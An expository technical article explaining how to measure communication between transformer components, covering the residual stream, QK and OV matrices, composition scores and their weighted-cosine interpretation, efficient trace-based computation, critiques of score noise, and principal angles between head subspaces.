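# Measuring how much two network components communicate through shared subspaces

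## How components of a transformer pass information to each other

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and runs the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network runs, and they want to know which of these components pass information to which others.

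A head in layer 3 and a head in layer 9 connect only through a shared vector. Whether the later head picks up the earlier head's output depends on which directions of that vector the earlier one writes to and the later one reads from. Measuring how much they communicate therefore starts with comparing those directions.

### The residual stream

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the shared vector the residual stream. At each token position it starts as the token's embedding, the vector the model learned for that token, plus in some models a vector for the position. Every head and every MLP computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Nothing overwrites it. The vector that reaches a given layer at position i is therefore a running sum:

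x_i = embedding + position vector + Σ (outputs at i of all earlier components)

"Writing" to the stream means this addition, and "reading" means multiplying the stream by a fixed matrix. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so the result is also a sum, with each term coming from one writer. For example, a neuron that reads along a direction r receives r·x_i, which equals r·embedding, plus r·position vector, plus one term r·Δ for each earlier output Δ. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) uses this decomposition to survey whole models.

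The split holds only up to the reader's first nonlinear step (a neuron's activation function, or the softmax that turns attention scores into weights). It also attributes information to the last component that wrote it, even if that component only relayed it from an earlier one. Layer normalization, a rescaling that most transformers apply before each read, is a smaller problem. Elhage and colleagues fold all of it into the neighbouring weights except one division, which scales every term at that token by the same number.

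The residual stream has too few dimensions for every component to have its own directions, so even unrelated components have to share them. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and a stream of 768 dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons up to that point outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one.

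Some recent models replace the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of large models that carry several parallel streams. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams and writes back to all of them with another set of weights. A small matrix mixes the streams in between. The model computes these weights separately for each token. Each weight is a single non-negative number for one stream or pair of streams, so an earlier output can change in length but not direction before it reaches a later layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a different replacement, a weighted sum of earlier layer outputs whose weights also vary by token. This sum likewise changes the length of each earlier output but not its direction.

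*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. That seems right about strength but too pessimistic about direction. A multi-stream model adds a second condition, that the writer must put its output into a stream from which the reader takes its input. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this condition matters in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four streams. A typical attention or MLP sublayer in that model effectively uses about two of them, and in layers 22–42 the streams hardly mix. Replacing the mixing matrices in those layers with ones that do no mixing raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.9%, compared with 41% for the same replacement in layers 0–21.

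### Heads and neurons as matrices

An attention head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. In GPT-2 small, each has 768 rows and 64 columns. At every position, the head uses the first three to compress the 768-dimensional stream into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The attention logit is the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j, divided by √64. It is a raw score for how much position i should take from position j. Softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using those weights, and W_O maps the average back to 768 dimensions.

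The 64-number vectors in the middle are internal bookkeeping. Only two products show on the stream:

W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_OV = W_O W_Vᵀ

The QK matrix sets where the head attends, since the logit is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √64. The OV matrix sets what the head moves, since its output at position i is W_OV times the attention-weighted average of the stream vectors. Both matrices are 768 × 768, but each maps through only 64 dimensions, so its rank (the number of independent directions it can output) is at most 64. A head can therefore write into at most a twelfth of the stream's dimensions, and one head can easily write only to directions that another doesn't read.

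An MLP neuron is simpler still, because its read and write maps both have rank one. It reads from the residual stream along a single direction, applies its activation function to the resulting number, multiplies a single write direction by the result, and adds the product to the stream.

### Subspaces in numbers

Suppose the stream had three dimensions, and a writer's matrix turned the input (x₁, x₂, x₃) into the output (3x₁, 4x₁, x₂). This output equals 5x₁u₁ + x₂u₂, where u₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and u₂ = (0, 0, 1). The possible outputs therefore form a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace of the stream. Since u₁ and u₂ have length 1 and are perpendicular, they are an orthonormal basis of the plane.

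To project a vector onto the plane, take its dot product with each basis vector, multiply that basis vector by the result, and add the products. The vector (2, 1, 3) has dot product 2 with u₁ and 3 with u₂, so its projection is 2u₁ + 3u₂ = (1.2, 1.6, 3). The remainder, (0.8, −0.6, 0), is perpendicular to every vector the writer can produce. If the columns of a matrix V are the basis vectors, the projection of x is VVᵀx and the remainder is x − VVᵀx. Wang uses the second formula to delete chosen directions from a running model.

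Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such a basis for any matrix. It breaks the matrix into rank-one pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a gain called the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. For this writer, the input direction (1, 0, 0) goes to u₁ with gain 5, and (0, 1, 0) goes to u₂ with gain 1. The third input coordinate has gain 0, so it doesn't affect the output.

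Three downstream neurons each read along a different direction. The first reads along u₁ and receives 5x₁. The second reads along u₂ and receives x₂. The third reads along (0.8, −0.6, 0) and receives 2.4x₁ − 2.4x₁, which is zero on every input. The first two neurons are equally well aligned with the writer's plane, but the first gets five times the gain of the second. Whether to count that difference is a choice, and the measures in use differ on it.

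The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning on their own. If the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it are rotated together, the model behaves exactly as before. A sensible measure of communication has to stay the same under such a rotation, so it can compare subspaces and the angles between them, but not individual coordinates.

### Three ways into a later head

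A neuron has one input. A head has three, and an earlier head's output can enter through any of them. Expanding the attention logit separates two of the routes. Pick one earlier head as the writer, call its output at position i w_i, and call everything else in the stream there s_i, so that x_i = s_i + w_i. Multiplying out the reader's logit (and leaving aside the √64) gives four terms:

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = s_iᵀ W_QK s_j + s_iᵀ W_QK w_j + w_iᵀ W_QK s_j + w_iᵀ W_QK w_j

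The term s_iᵀ W_QK s_j does not involve the writer. In s_iᵀ W_QK w_j, the writer's output is at the candidate source position j and enters through the key, which is K-composition. In w_iᵀ W_QK s_j, its output is at the attending position i and enters through the query, which is Q-composition. The writer's output is its OV matrix times the average it takes of its inputs, so the key route depends on W_QK W_OV and the query route on W_QKᵀ W_OV, where W_QK comes from the reader and W_OV from the writer. Without the transpose, the second product would measure the key route again. The remaining term, w_iᵀ W_QK w_j, has the writer's output on both sides. It contains both products and is zero if either product is zero, and Wang does not count it as a separate channel.

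In V-composition, the reader multiplies the writer's output by its OV matrix, so the writer's contribution becomes the reader's W_OV times the writer's W_OV. This changes what information the reader moves, whereas K- and Q-composition change where it attends. Two heads joined by V-composition act like a single head with a combined attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score to measure how large the matrix product for each type of composition is relative to its factors.

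Many newer models, including the Pythia family in Wang's survey, use rotary position embeddings, which insert a rotation between W_Q and W_K that depends on the distance from i to j. The expansion still works if it is done separately for each distance.

### Two circuits with known wiring

A measure of communication needs to be tested on cases where the answer is known. For K-composition, the standard case is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences: after A B … A, it predicts B. A previous-token head attends from B to A and writes information about A at B's position. When A appears again, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from it. This query matches the key at B's position, which now contains information about A, so the head attends to B and its OV matrix raises B's logit. A plot of the induction head's attention shows that it attends to B, but not that this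 depends on the earlier head.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by behaviour rather than wiring. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time and must raise that token's logit. *some common confusion about induction heads*, a LessWrong post, argues that readers often confuse this definition with the one based on wiring and wrongly believe that researchers have worked out the mechanism in larger models. In GPT-2 small, the wiring does appear to match the theory. In Wang's survey, one previous-token head, 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero), is the strongest writer into the keys of every induction head.

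The behavioural evidence in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later set the outputs of all induction heads to zero in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their predictions of synthetic sequences fell to chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of heads that copies whole words or phrases. Without the token-level induction heads, a model paraphrases text it would otherwise copy verbatim.

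The other test case involves all three kinds of composition. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that first mentions Mary and John together and then breaks off at "John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In 99.3% of cases, the model ranks the right name above the other one. *Interpretability in the Wild* traces this behavior to 26 attention heads in seven classes. The main links between them are as follows.

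| Writer | Reader | Enters through | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Keys | Which token came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads and induction heads | S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Values | Where the repeated name first stood |
| S-inhibition heads | Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Queries | A signal that lowers attention to the repeated name |

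The name movers then copy the name they still attend to, Mary, to the output. Wang and colleagues found the links with path patching, which reruns the model while replacing the signal on one route with the signal from a sentence about three unrelated names. Variants of the method show that the value link carries the position of the repeated name and hardly any information about which name it is. Altering the position information in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position did less than 8% as much. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) used two pairs of heads from this circuit as test cases, 3.0 into 7.9 through values and 7.9 into 9.9 through queries.

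The circuit is more useful for checking whether a measure misses real connections than for checking whether it reports false ones. The circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance on the task, so missing its main links counts against a measure. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, and the analysis did not cover the MLPs. A high score for a pair outside the circuit may therefore reflect a real connection that nobody has traced.

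### What "communicate" can mean

The word covers at least four claims, and a measurement that supports one of them can leave the others untouched.

The weakest claim is that the weights permit a channel, meaning that the product of the reader's matrix and the writer's is well away from zero. You can check this from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. Wang says explicitly that the communication map shows these potential connections and does not show that the coupled pairs exchange anything on a given input.

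Two components can share geometry without communicating, meaning that their subspaces overlap or their activations arrange the same examples in similar ways. Principal angles, subspace overlap and CKA measure shared geometry, but they are symmetric, so they can't show which component sends information and which receives it. Two heads in the same layer can write into the same plane, but neither can receive anything from the other because both read the residual stream before either adds to it. Overlap can also come from anisotropy, where all components crowd into a few common directions.

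Showing that information passes between two components on a given input requires running the model and checking whether the writer's output has any extent along the reader's directions, or whether one component's activity predicts the other's. The downstream neuron that reads x₂ receives nothing when x₂ is zero, even though its weights connect it to x₂. Wang compared pairs of GPT-2 neurons whose write and read directions have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value. On ordinary text, their activations had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. The weights clearly help predict which connections are used, but a correlation of 0.31 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and two neurons' activations can also correlate because both respond to something else.

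Finally, the signal passed between components may change the model's behaviour. Testing this requires an intervention that removes or replaces the signal. A large effect is good evidence if matched controls show none, but a small effect is much harder to interpret. In the IOI task, the name movers normally carry the answer, yet when Wang and colleagues knocked them all out at once, performance dropped by only 5% because other heads that had contributed little took over the copying.

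## Scoring a pair from its weights with composition scores

Let W be the matrix through which an earlier component writes to the residual stream, and R the matrix through which a later component reads from it. The composition score divides the size of the product RW by the sizes of R and W. The score is low if R reads little from the directions that W writes to. Computing it requires only the weights, but the stored weights need some preparation first.

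### Preparing the weights

Between the stream and every reader sits layer normalization (LayerNorm). It subtracts the mean of x's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, and adds a learned shift:

LN(x) = diag(γ) P x / std(x) + β

Here P is the matrix that subtracts the mean, γ is the list of scales and β the list of shifts. P and γ are the same on every input, so they can move into the weights. If M is one of a head's reading matrices (W_Q, W_K or W_V), then

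Mᵀ LN(x) = M̃ᵀ x / std(x) + Mᵀβ, where M̃ = P diag(γ) M

Wang replaces every reading matrix with its M̃ before scoring. Without this step, the score would count a reader's weights on coordinates that γ has scaled almost to zero. Each LayerNorm has its own γ, so the same raw matrix could read quite different directions in two different layers.

The writers need a matching correction. Because P removes the mean, no reader receives a component that is equal in all coordinates, but a writer may put part of its output in that direction. Wang subtracts this part from the writing matrices and remarks that doing so changes no coupling. The subtraction leaves the product RW unchanged but shrinks the norm of W, which is in the denominator of the score, so the score goes up. If a tenth of a writer's squared weight lies in the all-equal direction, centering raises its squared score with every reader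 by a ninth. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. In those models the all-equal direction carries signal like any other, and centering would delete that signal.

The division by std(x) depends on the input, so it isn't part of the weights. It doesn't change how a reader's writers rank at any one position, but it can distort other comparisons. An attention logit contains a factor of 1/std(x_j), so the same key signal counts for more at a source position where the stream vector is short. A writer that adds a very long vector also shrinks every other signal in the next read, and no score built from RW includes that effect. Elhage and colleagues also point out that paths through different layers go through different divisions, so their strengths are hard to compare.

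### Why the key side needs the whole QK matrix

For a head, R depends on which input is being scored. It is the OV matrix for values, the QK matrix for keys and the transpose of the QK matrix for queries. For a neuron, R is its read direction. Wang extends the scheme to the ends of the model, treating the embedding matrix as a writer and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits, as a reader.

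K-composition is scored with the whole QK matrix, even though only W_K is applied to the stream at the source position, because a key affects attention only through its dot product with a query. Suppose a head's W_K has two perpendicular columns of length 1, k₁ and k₂, and the matching columns of W_Q are also perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 0.01. A writer that writes only along k₂ changes the keys but barely changes the attention scores, because the matching column of W_Q is so short. The squared score would be 0.5 with W_K alone as the reader, but it is about 0.0001 with the whole QK matrix, which is a much better description of how much the writer can affect the head's attention.

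A score based on W_K alone would also partly measure an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix A and W_K by the inverse transpose of A would change that score but leave the QK matrix and every logit the same.

### The score as a weighted average of angles

The measure has to be a matter of degree, because counting dimensions is useless for trained weights. *formalizing composition*, a forum post on how to define a measure of composition, starts from such a count, the share of the writer's output space that the reader doesn't map to zero. In GPT-2 small, a reading head maps 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions to zero, and a writing head's outputs fill 64. Two subspaces of those sizes generally meet only at the origin, so nearly every pair of heads would get the top score.

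Elhage and colleagues used the Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖ here, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

To see what C measures, break both matrices into their singular pieces. Let the reader have input directions v_k, output directions u_k and gains σ_k, and let the writer have output directions a_l, input directions b_l and gains τ_l. Then

R = Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ and W = Σ τ_l a_l b_lᵀ

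RW = Σ σ_k τ_l (v_k · a_l) u_k b_lᵀ

All these directions have length 1, so v_k · a_l is the cosine of the angle θ_kl between a direction the reader takes input from and a direction the writer writes to. The matrices u_k b_lᵀ each have norm 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the squared norm of the sum is just the sum of the squared coefficients:

‖RW‖² = Σ σ_k² τ_l² cos²θ_kl

By the same rule, ‖R‖² = Σ σ_k² and ‖W‖² = Σ τ_l². Now write p_k for the share of the reader's total squared gain that direction k carries, and q_l for the writer's share in direction l. Dividing gives

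C² = Σ p_k q_l cos²θ_kl

The weights p_k q_l add up to one, so C² is an average of squared cosines, with each pair of directions weighted by the gain both sides give it. Wang calls C the coupling coefficient and proves this identity for every type of component. Gain therefore counts in this measure. The three-dimensional writer described earlier had gains of 5 and 1, and two downstream neurons read exactly along its two output directions. The neuron on the strong direction gets C² = 25/26, and the one on the weak direction gets 1/26.

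C² can also be read as a ratio of signal power. If the writer's inputs are random, with variance 1 in every direction, the reader receives a signal with average squared length ‖RW‖². If the writer's output had the same average squared length but were spread evenly over all d dimensions of the stream, the reader would receive ‖R‖²‖W‖²/d. The ratio of the two is d·C². A value of C² = 1/d, which is also the average for randomly turned subspaces, means the writer's directions match this reader no better than average. A head's actual inputs are far from evenly spread, so the ratio describes the weights rather than the signals that pass between the components in practice.

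C ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 exactly when RW = 0, and it reaches 1 only if both matrices have rank one and their directions coincide. This can happen with two neurons, for which C is the absolute cosine between the write direction and the read direction. Most pairs cannot get near 1, even when perfectly aligned. For example, two heads that share all 64 of their directions, with equal gain on each, have C² = 64 × (1/64)² = 1/64, or C = 0.125.

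To deal with this, Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a different denominator, which *formalizing composition* reports. They sort both sets of gains from largest to smallest, multiply them pairwise, and divide ‖RW‖ by the Euclidean norm of the resulting list. That norm is the largest value ‖RW‖ can take for those gains, so the two heads above would score 1. However, a reader that passes on the whole stream unchanged also scores 1 with every writer, although it selects nothing. Under the original definition, that reader gets C² = 1/d, the chance value. The new score's chance level also depends on both sets of gains, whereas C² has the same chance level for all pairs. The original score seems better for comparing thousands of pairs, as long as one remembers that 0.125 can be the highest score a pair's gains allow.

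C squares the cosines, so a reader that amplifies a signal gets the same score as one that inverts it. Elhage and colleagues therefore had to check the sign separately when they claimed that a pair of heads formed an induction circuit, since matching a token to its earlier occurrence requires the product to be positive in a particular sense. They found that the eigenvalues of the combined matrix from tokens to attention scores were strongly biased towards positive values.

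### An example in twelve dimensions

Suppose a stream has d = 12, a writer has two output directions, and a reader has two input directions. The writer and reader have one direction in common. The writer's other direction is perpendicular to both of the reader's, and vice versa. Only one of the four squared cosines is then nonzero, and it equals 1, so C² is the writer's share on the common direction times the reader's share on it.

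If the writer has a gain of 3 on the common direction and 1 on its private one, its squared gains are 9 and 1, so the common direction carries 0.9 of the total. If the reader's gains are 2 and 1, the common direction carries 0.8 of its total. Then ‖RW‖² = 36, ‖R‖²‖W‖² = 5 × 10 = 50, and C² = 0.72. Swapping the two gains within each component leaves the common direction with 0.1 of the writer's squared gain and 0.2 of the reader's, and C² falls to 0.02, below the chance value of 1/12 (about 0.083).

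| Writer's gains (common, private) | Reader's gains (common, private) | C² | C | C² divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 8.6 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 2.2 |
| 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The subspaces are identical in all four rows, so a measure that depends only on which directions the two sides use would give all four rows the same value.

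The pair in the last row can still communicate through the common direction, which has a combined gain of 1, and the reader receives whatever the writer puts on it. If the writer's input on that route is ten times as large as on its other one, the weak direction will carry more signal than the strong one. A score below chance means that most of the pair's gain is in directions the other side doesn't use, so a low C is weak evidence against a channel, particularly a narrow one.

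### Computing it without large products

In GPT-2 small, a direct computation forms two 768 × 768 matrices for each pair of heads and multiplies them, and each product takes about 450 million multiplications. The model has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, each with three routes, so the total is roughly 10¹³ operations. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia-6.9B would need about 10¹⁷ operations, and its combined matrices would take up 137 GB of memory.

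Wang avoids this by never forming the large matrices. For K-composition, the product is W_Q W_Kᵀ W_O W_Vᵀ, with the first two factors from the reader and the last two from the writer. The middle pair gives a small matrix X = W_Kᵀ W_O, only 64 × 64 in GPT-2 small. The squared Frobenius norm of any matrix is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of its transpose times itself, and inside a trace the first factor can move to the end. With g_Q = W_Qᵀ W_Q, g_V = W_Vᵀ W_V and so on, this gives

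‖RW‖² = tr(W_V Xᵀ g_Q X W_Vᵀ) = tr(Xᵀ g_Q X g_V)

The other two routes work the same way. In this table, W_O in the middle column and g_V in the right-hand column belong to the writer, and everything else belongs to the reader.

| The writer's output enters through | X | ‖RW‖² |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | W_Kᵀ W_O | tr(Xᵀ g_Q X g_V) |
| Queries | W_Qᵀ W_O | tr(Xᵀ g_K X g_V) |
| Values | W_Vᵀ W_O | tr(Xᵀ g_O X g_V) |

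The denominators need only tr(g_Q g_K) for a QK matrix and tr(g_O g_V) for an OV matrix. Each g depends on a single head, so the program computes it once and reuses it for all pairs. The result is exact, and the computation per pair falls by a factor of (d/d_head)², where d_head is the width of the head's internal vectors. This factor is 144 for GPT-2 small and 1,024 for Pythia-6.9B. On one consumer graphics card, Wang filled the head-to-head tables in 0.1 seconds for GPT-2 small and 14 seconds for Pythia-6.9B.

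The same table covers the leftover term in the attention logit, where the writer's output appears on both the query and key sides. Its normalized size can't exceed the smaller of the pair's K and Q scores. Wang found that it was at most 0.35 of that limit across all 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small, which supports leaving it out.

Reordering factors cyclically is valid only inside the trace. Although tr(AB) = tr(BA), ‖AB‖ and ‖BA‖ can differ. If A sends the second coordinate to the first and B keeps only the first coordinate, then AB is zero and BA is not. Elhage and colleagues made this mistake in their software, which applied the cyclic shortcut to the Frobenius norm itself. For K-composition, it computed the norm of W_Kᵀ W_O W_Vᵀ W_Q (in the notation used here) instead of W_Q W_Kᵀ W_O W_Vᵀ. The faulty quantity measures whether the later head builds its queries from the same subspace that the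 earlier head moves data out of. An induction head does this with a previous-token head, so the figure showed the expected circuit clearly but hid most of the other composition. In a later correction, they reported that the model contains more composition than it had seemed. Computing a few pairs by the direct method and comparing the results takes little computation and helps guard against this error.

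### Biases, rotary positions and shared keys

If a head adds a bias b_Q to its queries, its logit (W_Qᵀx_i + b_Q) · (W_Kᵀx_j + b_K) includes the term b_Q · W_Kᵀx_j, which the QK matrix doesn't contain. Through this term, a writer at the source position can raise or lower attention to that position whatever the query is. LayerNorm's shift β has the same effect as a bias, so the term can exist even in a model without explicit query biases. The key bias can be ignored because, for a given query, it adds the same amount to the logit of every source position, and softmax cancels it.

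Elhage and colleagues suggest absorbing biases by adding a coordinate to the stream that always equals 1. This reproduces the model exactly, but makes the composition score C depend on the coordinate's arbitrary scale. Setting the coordinate to 10 and dividing the bias weights by 10 gives the same model but a different score. Scoring the direction W_K b_Q on its own, as if it were a neuron's read direction, avoids this problem.

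Merullo and colleagues list rotary position embeddings as a limitation of their method because, in their view, the rotation prevents a clean calculation of Q- and K-composition. V-composition doesn't involve the rotation. They mention scoring W_Q and W_K separately as an untested workaround, but this would bring back the problem of keys that no query matches. It also seems unnecessary. If T is the rotation for a given distance, the QK matrix becomes W_Q T W_Kᵀ, and the factored formula for keys changes only by replacing g_Q with Tᵀ g_Q T in both the numerator and the denominator. Each pair of heads then has a separate score for each distance. Wang's formula contains no rotation, so for the rotary Pythia models it gives the score at distance zero. That may not be the relevant distance for an induction head, which attends to tokens far back.

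Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own W_Q and W_O but share one W_K and one W_V. The formulas still hold for each head, but the scores within a group are not independent evidence. Heads that share W_K also share X, and their K-scores with a given writer differ only through g_Q. If a writer aligns with a key matrix shared by eight heads, that single alignment can produce eight high scores.

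### Which rescalings change the score

Multiplying R or W by a constant does not change C. Neither does rotating the reader's outputs or the writer's inputs, or rotating the whole stream for every component at once. An invertible change of coordinates inside a head also leaves C unchanged, because it does not alter the QK and OV matrices.

Because of the first invariance, multiplying one head's OV matrix by ten would leave every score involving that head unchanged, even though it would change the model's behavior a great deal. C measures how well two components fit each other, not how much signal passes between them, so two pairs with equal scores can differ widely in how strongly the writer affects the reader.

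Scaling directions by different amounts does change C, because it shifts the shares p and q. This is the main objection Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) raise in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They note that inserting any invertible matrix A and its inverse between the factors leaves the product the same, since RW = (RA)(A⁻¹W), but generally changes ‖R‖‖W‖, so the score depends on how one splits the product. They also report that the scores change substantially under standard weight preprocessing.

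How serious this objection is depends on whether the model itself fixes the split. In a network with no normalization, the objection holds in full, because one could multiply every writer by A⁻¹ and every reader by A and get different scores from exactly the same behavior. LayerNorm removes most of this freedom. It divides by the standard deviation of the coordinates, which is the length of the centered stream vector up to a constant, so a change of coordinates that stretches some directions more than others would change what the model does. The only exception is moving scale between γ and the reading matrices, and folding γ in removes that option. The remaining changes are rotation and overall scale, which don't affect C. The dependence on A is therefore mostly a theoretical worry for prepared weights but a real one for raw weights, and scores from two studies are comparable only if both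 prepared the weights in the same way.

Preparation doesn't remove the objection that C favors directions with large gains. Yamagiwa and colleagues observe that V-composition scores tend to fall as the norms in the denominator rise. Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change the score, so large norms alone can't be the cause. A likely explanation is that heads with large norms put most of their gain in a few directions that other heads mostly don't use.

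### Early results and the complaint about noise

Elhage and colleagues introduced the score on a two-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs. They computed all three kinds of composition between each first-layer and each second-layer head, then subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. The clearest signal was K-composition between one first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token, and several second-layer heads that turned out to be induction heads. The corrected figure still shows this, and also shows that two of the induction heads draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. In a separate ablation, which the software error didn't affect, they removed all the paths that run through two OV matrices in a row. These paths contributed little to the model's predictions, so in this model low V-composition scores went with a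 small causal effect.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the score through training. The model had the same two-layer design, with about 3 million parameters and a 256-dimensional stream. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500. The circuit's first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token between steps 6,500 and 17,000. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, the second-layer heads began attending to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the model's ability to use its context improved at about the same time.

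Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the wiring forms before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. This is slightly too strong, because they also report a small rise in previous-token attention in some first-layer heads during the earlier period, when the model was also learning common short phrases. They used the composition scores to help identify which first-layer heads belonged to the circuit, so those heads' high final scores are unsurprising, and the timing is more informative. If the same timing holds in other models, a rising score could reveal a circuit before it shows in behavior.

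Other researchers have found the score hard to use. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, compared it with ablations. They removed first-layer heads one at a time and tested how well a single pair of heads, one from each layer, could do the task alone. The composition scores showed the main links that the ablations found: K-composition from head 2 of layer 1 into heads 1 and 3 of layer 2, and V-composition from head 6 of layer 1 into head 3 of layer 2. But the scores were, in the paper's words, "overall way noisier".

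Merullo and colleagues scored pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact in the indirect-object task, and found the results "largely noisy and uninterpretable". The known pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs with a random head. Yamagiwa and colleagues took the 20 highest scores for each of the three routes in the same model. The heads in those pairs included 16 with a known role, mostly from the indirect-object circuit, and 30 without one. This is weaker evidence against the scores than their failure to pick out known pairs, because a head without a known role may simply be one that nobody has studied.

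Model size alone doesn't seem to explain the noise in composition scores. Merullo and colleagues treat it as a problem of larger models and cite *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, but that paper's comparison covers only heads in layers 1 and 2. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found the score noisy in a two-layer attention-only model. Only one of the two pairs that joined a previous-token head to the strongest induction head had a high K-composition score, while many unrelated pairs scored fairly high. The researchers identified the heads by their attention patterns, not by intervention, so the low-scoring pair may communicate little.

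The weighted-cosine identity suggests a better explanation. For two heads in GPT-2 small, C² is a sum over 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of directions. Suppose the heads share one direction perfectly, their other directions are aligned no better than chance, and all gains are equal. The shared direction adds 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, to a chance value of 1/768, or about 0.0013. This raises C² by less than a fifth, which is easy to miss among thousands of pairs of heads whose other directions overlap to varying degrees. To double the chance value, the shared direction would need about 3.6% of the squared gain on each side, more than twice an equal share. One shared direction is hard to detect because the score adds up the overlap between all the directions, not because of measurement error, since the weights are fixed.

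This also helps explain why the score has worked well on induction circuits. To match tokens across a whole vocabulary, a previous-token head has to pass on a lot of information about the preceding token, which takes many directions. Merullo and colleagues found that the query and value links they studied used only one or two directions, but they found no similarly small set of directions for the key link between a previous-token head and an induction head. Wang also identified the previous-token head 4.11 using whole-matrix scores alone.

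The two groups that reported noise addressed it differently. Merullo and colleagues kept the gains but scored each of a head's singular directions separately, so that the other 63 directions would not obscure a narrow channel. Yamagiwa and colleagues discarded the gains and compared only the subspaces.

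## Comparing subspaces with principal angles and overlap

Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other, ignoring gains. The columns of a writer's W_O span every direction it can write to, and the columns of a reader's W_Q, W_K or W_V span every direction that can affect its queries, keys or values. In GPT-2 small, each of these subspaces is 64-dimensional, within a 768-dimensional residual stream.

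### Principal angles

The first principal angle between two subspaces, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. There are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions, so two 64-dimensional subspaces have 64. An angle of 0° corresponds to a direction that both subspaces contain, and an angle of 90° to a direction in one that is perpendicular to everything in the other. The full list of angles completely describes the subspaces' relative position, so if two pairs of subspaces have the same dimensions and the same angles, some rotation of the stream carries one pair onto the other.

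The search has an exact solution. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis of one subspace and the columns of U′ an orthonormal basis of the other. Unit vectors in the two subspaces have the form Ug and U′g′, where g and g′ have length 1, and their dot product is gᵀ(UᵀU′)g′. The largest value this can take is the largest singular value of UᵀU′. The later angles correspond to the later singular values in the same way, so

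cos θ_i = σ_i(UᵀU′)

The procedure for a pair of heads is short:

1. Compute an orthonormal basis U for the columns of the writer's W_O, and a basis U′ for the columns of the reader's W_Q, W_K or W_V.
2. Multiply them to get UᵀU′, which is 64 × 64 in GPT-2 small.
3. Take its singular values. These are the cosines of the principal angles.

You can compute the bases with QR decomposition, which makes the columns perpendicular one after another, or with SVD. QR takes less computation, but SVD also sorts the directions by gain, which matters if you want to keep only some of them.

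The three-dimensional writer from earlier has the output plane spanned by u₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and u₂ = (0, 0, 1). If a reader takes input from the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then UᵀU′ has 0.6 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The cosines are therefore 1 and 0.6, and the principal angles are 0° and about 53°. The 0° angle corresponds to the third coordinate axis, which both planes contain, and the 53° angle is between u₁ and (1, 0, 0).

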